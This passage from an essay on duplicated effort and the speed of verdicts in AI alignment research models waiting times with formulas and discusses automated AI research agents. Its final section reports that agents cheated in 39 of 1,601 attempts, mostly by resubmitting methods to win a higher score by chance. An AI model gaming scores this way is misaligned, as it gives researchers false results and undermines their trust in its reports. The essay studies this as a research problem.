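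Wells and colleagues were in close contact with Arcadia Alignment, whose study simulated training by selecting from many attempts. They had seen an early draft of that study, Jacob Pfau worked on both projects, and each group thanked members of the other for comments.

*When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, came out in June 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train the players in a prover-estimator game and found problems with the incentives. They call it the first complete experiment of this kind. Kenton and colleagues claim to be the first to show that full training with debate reduces reward hacking on tasks that leave room for improvement, and Wells and colleagues knew of no published experiment that trained debaters who could choose their own position. All three claims can be true because each describes a slightly different experiment. When several teams make such narrow claims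 within a few months, their projects probably overlapped.

### Estimating the number of duplicates

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many duplicates to expect. Suppose that separate teams would make a particular discovery at an average rate of r per month, and that a team takes L months to publish after making it. For those L months, other teams don't know about the discovery and keep working. They continue to make it at the same rate, so the expected number of duplicates is:

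duplicates = r × L

If discoveries also arrive at random times, the chance of at least one duplicate is 1 − e^(−rL). Here are three examples:

| Average rate | Months to publish | Expected duplicates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year (r = 1/12) | 3 | 0.25 | 22% |
| One every three months (r = 1/3) | 3 | 1 | 63% |
| One every three months (r = 1/3) | 12 | 4 | 98% |

The rate itself depends on how many researchers are working on the problem. Publishing sooner reduces duplication at any given rate.

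Three months is a plausible delay for informal publication in this field. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did most of their follow-up to the interim report in January and February 2023, according to *Minor sparse coding update*, which Sharkey posted about two months later, on 30 April. A debate update from Anthropic in autumn 2023 took longer, since its author had written the main document several months before posting it. Formal publication at a conference or in a journal could easily take a year.

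The formula assumes that teams abandon a project as soon as someone else publishes the result, but a team that has nearly finished will usually publish anyway. If teams carry on when they are within W months of the discovery, the estimate becomes r(L + W). With r = 1/3, L = 3 and W = 2, this gives about 1.7 duplicates instead of 1.

It also assumes that teams work separately and at a steady rate. Contact between teams can reduce duplication, because people who hear about a project early may choose something else, or increase it by spreading the idea. Gemma Scope probably raised the rate temporarily by giving many people the tools for the same tests at once.

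A single example is weak evidence about the true rate of duplication. If the two SAE papers of 2023 count as a discovery with one duplicate, the probability of exactly one duplicate is 0.25 × e^(−0.25), or 19%, when the expected number is 0.25, and 37% when the expected number is 1. The evidence therefore favours the higher rate by only about two to one. Even that ratio is too high, since the two papers are a well-known example because they came out together.

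### Wasted effort or useful replication

A duplicate can show whether the original result was right, even though it adds no new discovery. If each study has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion and the errors are independent, the chance that two studies are both wrong is 4%. If half of the 20% comes from a flaw that both studies share, such as a bad metric, the chance rises to about 11%. If every error comes from a shared flaw, the chance is still 20%, and the duplicate provides no evidence about whether the conclusion is right.

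By this standard, much of the 2024 work on SAE design had limited value as replication. Several teams showed that shrinkage and similar problems could be fixed, but because they relied on much the same scores, their results don't confirm that the fixes made SAEs more useful.

The overlap in debate training was more productive because the judge remained reliable in only one of the two studies, so either study alone could have been misleading. Testing four versions three times each also cost Wells and colleagues only about $3,000, by their account.

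Duplication becomes more wasteful when teams don't publish their failures. Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to reduce reward hacking before reporting their results on debate. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. In the other, the model had to split its solution into short numbered steps. Both did worse than the baseline. The team described these failures in an appendix, which might save another group from repeating them, but many failed experiments are never published.

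Informal posts preserve some of this work. Google DeepMind's progress update included replications and negative results that the team did not consider ready for a paper. In one replication, Anthropic's method for reviving latents that had stopped activating did worse than an older method until the team modified it. Sharkey and colleagues had little time for their project but still shared their small update as a set of slides. Anthropic's early attempt at training debaters is also available only as a forum post. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* cites it as finding no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Without that post, debate training would seem to have worked on the first attempt.

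Unpublished failures affect the timelines as well as the count of duplicates. Kantamneni and colleagues were surprised that there were so few negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks. Perhaps few people had run such tests, but some may have tried SAEs on a practical problem, found no benefit and published nothing. In that case, some researchers would have known the answer well before September 2024, and the 12 months before the first controlled test would partly reflect the delay in publishing disappointing results.

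## Would fewer researchers have taken much longer

Although we can't rerun the history of CCS or SAEs with a quarter of the researchers, we can write a formula for how the time needed to confirm or refute a method might depend on the number of researchers. We can then look for evidence about each part of the formula.

### A formula for the waiting time

A simple version is:

T = s + c / n^θ

Here T is the time from a method's first publication to a verdict, n is the number of researchers working on the method, and c is the amount of work the verdict takes. The delay s is time that extra people can't shorten, such as the wait for a capable or openly available model, or the weeks even a fast team needs to run an experiment and write it up. The exponent θ measures how well the researchers' efforts add up. If θ is 1, twice as many researchers do the work in half the time. The more they duplicate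 one another's work, the lower θ is, and if θ is 0, extra people make no difference.

Suppose a verdict took 12 months and s was 6, so the work took the other 6. With a quarter of the researchers, the work takes 4^θ times as long. If θ is 1, that is 24 months, for a total of 30. If θ is 0.5, it is 12 months, for a total of 18. The table shows how many months the smaller field would need for other values, always for a verdict that took the full field 12:

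| | s = 0 | s = 6 | s = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| θ = 0.5 | 24 | 18 | 15 |
| θ = 1 | 48 | 30 | 21 |

The smaller field could therefore need anything from one extra month to three extra years.

To see how duplication lowers θ, suppose there are ten possible tests of a method and each team picks one at random without asking the others. On average, five teams try 4.1 different tests, ten teams try 6.5, and twenty teams try 8.8. Going from five teams to ten increases the number of different tests by 59%, which corresponds to a θ of 0.67. Going from ten to twenty increases it by only 35%, which corresponds to a θ of 0.43. So θ probably falls as a field becomes more crowded, and losing half the teams would slow a crowded field less than a small one.

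For CCS, s was probably little more than the length of one project, since the language models in the original study were already public and the theorem doesn't require a model. s is harder to estimate for SAEs. Gemma Scope came out 11 months after the first SAE paper, and independent agreement followed 5 months later. If the tests had to wait for Gemma Scope, a field with a quarter as many researchers would have needed 21 months instead of 16, assuming a θ of 0.5. But the probing test would probably have given a similar answer with older SAEs, so some of those 11 months were avoidable. A smaller field might also have taken longer to build Gemma Scope.

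### Estimates from the economics of science

Nobody appears to have measured θ for alignment research. The closest substitute comes from economists who study how research effort turns into economic growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many models of the time predicted an effect of the scale of research on growth that the data from industrialised countries did not show. He proposed a modified model, and economists now often write its law of progress as:

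growth rate of A = δ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ describes how having more people do research at the same time affects the rate of progress. The time required for a small, fixed advance in technology is proportional to 1/I^λ, so λ plays the same role as θ.

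In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) call the case where λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. It can happen by accident, when two researchers make the same improvement without knowing about each other, or on purpose, when firms race for a patent.

Estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined results from many studies and got an average of about 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research by labour. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, gives a λ of about 0.4 for human labour on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. This estimate may be more relevant, because Stockfish's developers also work on shared code and can measure whether a change helped. In the example with s = 6, a quarter of the researchers would need about 14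 months if θ were 0.2 and about 16 if it were 0.4.

The Stockfish figure comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which also shows why such numbers are hard to get. For the whole US economy, their best estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, so the plausible range runs from below zero to almost 3. The number of researchers and the level of productivity had both risen steadily since 1948, with a correlation of 0.974, so one can't tell from the data whether each researcher achieved less because of duplication or because ideas had become harder to find. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating these two effects.

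Newer work on AI research has a similar limitation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the overall return to research from growth in algorithmic efficiency and in research effort. This return combines λ with β, so it doesn't show how much researchers duplicate one another's work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, which makes it hard to tell how much the extra researchers contributed.

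Even a precise value of λ would be an uncertain guide to θ, because economic growth comes from a huge number of improvements, while a single good experiment may refute a claim. Researchers could estimate θ more directly by comparing many alignment methods that different numbers of people worked on. But popular methods may also be easier to test, for example because their code is public, and the comparison would need to account for that.

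### What a crowd gives its critics

The formula holds the amount of work fixed, but a larger field can also make each test easier. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope and repeated their core results on another model with a second public collection, Llama Scope. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs and random controls with an open-source library and scored them with existing benchmarks. These tools exist largely because many people wanted to work on SAEs.

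If a field a quarter of the size had lacked such tools, and each test had taken twice the work, the verdict would have taken 30 months instead of 18, with s = 6 and θ = 0.5. That is the same time as in the case where θ is 1, so losing shared tools could matter as much as losing researchers.

Popularity also gives people a reason to test a method. Smith and colleagues tested SAEs because of the heavy investment in them, and few people would spend months refuting a method that nobody uses. Researchers might forget about a weak, unpopular method without ever finding out whether it works.

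The many researchers working on SAEs also tried them on many different tasks. Smith and colleagues changed direction because several such tests had failed, and a field with only a few teams would have had to run those tests one after another.

### How few people the critiques needed

On the other hand, the most important critiques came from small teams. Farquhar's team had six people, Kantamneni's five, Korznikov's six and Smith's eight. Roger and Emmons each wrote their critiques of CCS alone. The negative studies on unlearning, probing and harmful requests have 16 author credits, shared among 13 people. Rohin Shah co-authored both the refutation of CCS and DeepMind's negative result on SAEs, and Zachary Kenton, who also co-authored the CCS refutation, went on to lead two of the main debate studies. The effect of removing three quarters of the field at random would therefore have depended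 heavily on whether these people stayed.

The random controls also took little compute, about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE. Testing one design at five levels of sparsity, with the trained version and three random controls at each level, requires 20 training runs, or ten days on one processor. At $2 an hour, renting the processor would cost about $480.

However, this doesn't include the cost of what others gave the critics. Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope, and the clearest experiments against CCS used Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model that most outsiders could not run. The speed of a small team with access to a large laboratory's models therefore doesn't show how quickly a small field would have worked.

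CCS offers a way to estimate what a smaller field would have lost. At least five separate teams published substantial criticism of it in 2023: Roger, Emmons, Levinstein and Herrmann, Angsten and Hays, and Farquhar and colleagues. Suppose that each had an independent one in four chance of being part of the smaller field. The chance that at least one team remains is:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

The chance that at least two critiques remain is only 37%. So a field a quarter of the size would probably still have produced a good critique in 2023, but independent agreement would more often have come later. These odds are somewhat too low, because some researchers may have dropped a critique of their own after reading someone else's. They also depend on counting all five critiques as equally good, although only one contained the theorem.

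### Theories about crowded research

Philosophers and economists have studied whether scientists distribute themselves well across projects. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher assumed that scientists can choose between projects and know how promising each one is and how its chances of success depend on the number of people working on it. If they all join the most promising project, the last few to join contribute almost nothing. Kitcher showed that a desire for credit can spread them out, because a scientist on a less popular project shares the credit with fewer people.

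Suppose, as an invented example, that ten SAE teams choose between improving designs and testing SAEs against baselines. If n teams work on designs, the chance that they make a major improvement is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If n teams work on testing, the chance that they produce a decisive test is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). When all ten work on designs, they have about an 80% chance of success, and each team has about an 8% chance of getting the credit. If one team switches to testing, it has a 25% chance of success and would get all the credit. The switch lowers the chance of a design improvement by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

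Kitcher's model predicts that when many researchers are designing SAEs, some will eventually switch to testing them. This happened, but only after about a year and at least six new designs. The model may be too optimistic because it assumes that a negative result earns as much credit as a new method and that teams can switch without losing much of their earlier work.

The philosopher Michael Strevens asked in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) why scientists give nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. His answer assumes that a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society. If so, rewarding only the first discoverer makes good use of scientists' time, because it draws more of them to the most promising project than rewarding every successful project would. The assumption often fails for alignment methods, because a second discovery is also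 a replication. His model therefore predicts that the priority rule will lead to too few replications, as in the human studies of debate.

In Kevin Zollman's model, published in 2007 and developed further in 2010, scientists choose between two methods, see the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and then use whichever method looks better. Communities in which everyone sees every result settle on a method faster but more often choose the worse one. For example, if a new method works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, the new method still has a 26% chance of working four times or fewer in ten trials. If everyone sees that result first, they may all abandon the new method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

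Alignment researchers post results quickly and read the same websites, so Zollman's model predicts that they will sometimes give up on a good method too early. This has not fully happened with SAEs. Some researchers kept working on them after the negative results of early 2025, and their replies partly reversed the conclusion about steering. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the advantage of limited communication in Zollman's model appears only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when a small community gets little data and the two methods are almost equally good. The difference between SAEs and ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests was much clearer.

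In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied the quality of crowded research in structural biology. Biologists in this field work out the structures of proteins, and they have objective measures of how well a structure fits the data. Hill and Stein's model assumes that more time improves the work but raises the risk that a rival publishes first. In their data, researchers finished the most promising structures faster and less carefully. The pattern was weaker among groups with less reason to race for credit.

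If alignment research works the same way, crowding should produce faster verdicts that need more correction. Possible examples include the favourable early version of the SAE probing results and the steering comparison that seems to have underrated SAEs. But there is no evidence that either team was racing a rival, and researchers in uncrowded fields make similar mistakes. Crowded fields also correct mistakes faster, which could partly make up for the lower quality.

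### Why debate is a poor comparison

About 100 months after the first debate paper, separate teams still had not agreed on its main claim, while the explanation of CCS took 12 months. This gap is weak evidence that small fields are slow, because the two cases differ in every part of the formula. If the number of researchers alone explained the gap, with s = 0, the same amount of work, and θ = 0.5, CCS would need to have had about 69 times as many researchers as debate, because (100/12)² ≈ 69. This is hard to believe, since CCS was never a very large field. It probably attracted far fewer people than SAEs did, yet its verdict came sooner.

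For debate, s includes the wait for capable models, since language models that could argue well about a text were hardly available in 2018. The amount of work, c, is also larger because experiments with people need many judges.

Still, a lack of people may explain part of the delay. The 2022 experiments used human debaters, so a larger group could have run similar ones in 2018 or 2019. Those would have answered some questions about human judges several years earlier, but they wouldn't have shown whether training makes AI debaters honest.

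### AI agents as testers

AI agents can now run some alignment experiments by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five agents to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier work, then repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored each result. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and the agents produced 1,601 methods in all.

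Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for some of the same faults. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, excluding the graphics processors, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea.

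The comparison is biased towards the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The highest of 150 noisy scores would be about 2.6 standard errors too high even if all the methods were equally good. But the best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the improvement wasn't all luck.

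These agents were trying to improve scores, while a critic tests someone else's claim. But a baseline comparison involves much the same steps: choosing a method, training it, scoring it and trying again. If agents multiplied the number of testers by 100 in the earlier example, with s = 6 and θ = 0.5, the verdict would take 6.6 months instead of 12. Almost all of that would be delay that testers can't shorten, and the number of human researchers running experiments would hardly matter.

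Agents may duplicate one another even more than people do. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, and 95% of those for power seeking used one family of training methods. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared a single automated laboratory with three that worked in parallel and shared their papers. The three reached accuracy milestones sooner but repeated some of each other's work, and the total cost rose from $92 to about $280.

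It is unclear whether giving agents different starting points helps. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used nine agents to look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The agents improved faster and got better final results when each was assigned a different direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from assigning agents different human ideas, but they used a newer model on other tasks, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

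The agents did benefit from sharing. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read each other's results, the share of the possible improvement in sycophancy that the agents achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This comes from a single run of each version. It also doesn't contradict Zollman, whose model is about communities that settle permanently on the wrong method. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that seems to have been designed with a similar worry in mind. Its supervising agent is instructed to keep the other agents on their chosen research directions for a minimum time, without choosing the directions itself.

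In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents also found an unexpected use for CCS. The study measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels each method closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which closed 93%, used a CCS probe to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust, and used the weak labels to determine which end of the probe meant "true". This shows that agents can quickly find uses for a method after people have lost interest in it, though it doesn't support the original claim about CCS.

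Results from agents can mislead in familiar ways. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. An agent that did this while testing a claim could produce a false verdict, much as Kantamneni's team first found an advantage for SAEs by choosing the best test scores.

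Adding agents won't necessarily expose such errors. Five copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five separate teams. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, because many of its tasks have no clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

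People may therefore set the pace mainly by deciding what to test and how to score it. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are still pivotal when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Agents could have run the SAE probing comparisons within days of Gemma Scope's release, but if they had relied on the usual metrics, they might also have produced hundreds of new SAE designs that scored better without being more useful. In debate research, agents could run far more experiments with model judges, but researchers would still need human judges and have to wait for more capable debaters.
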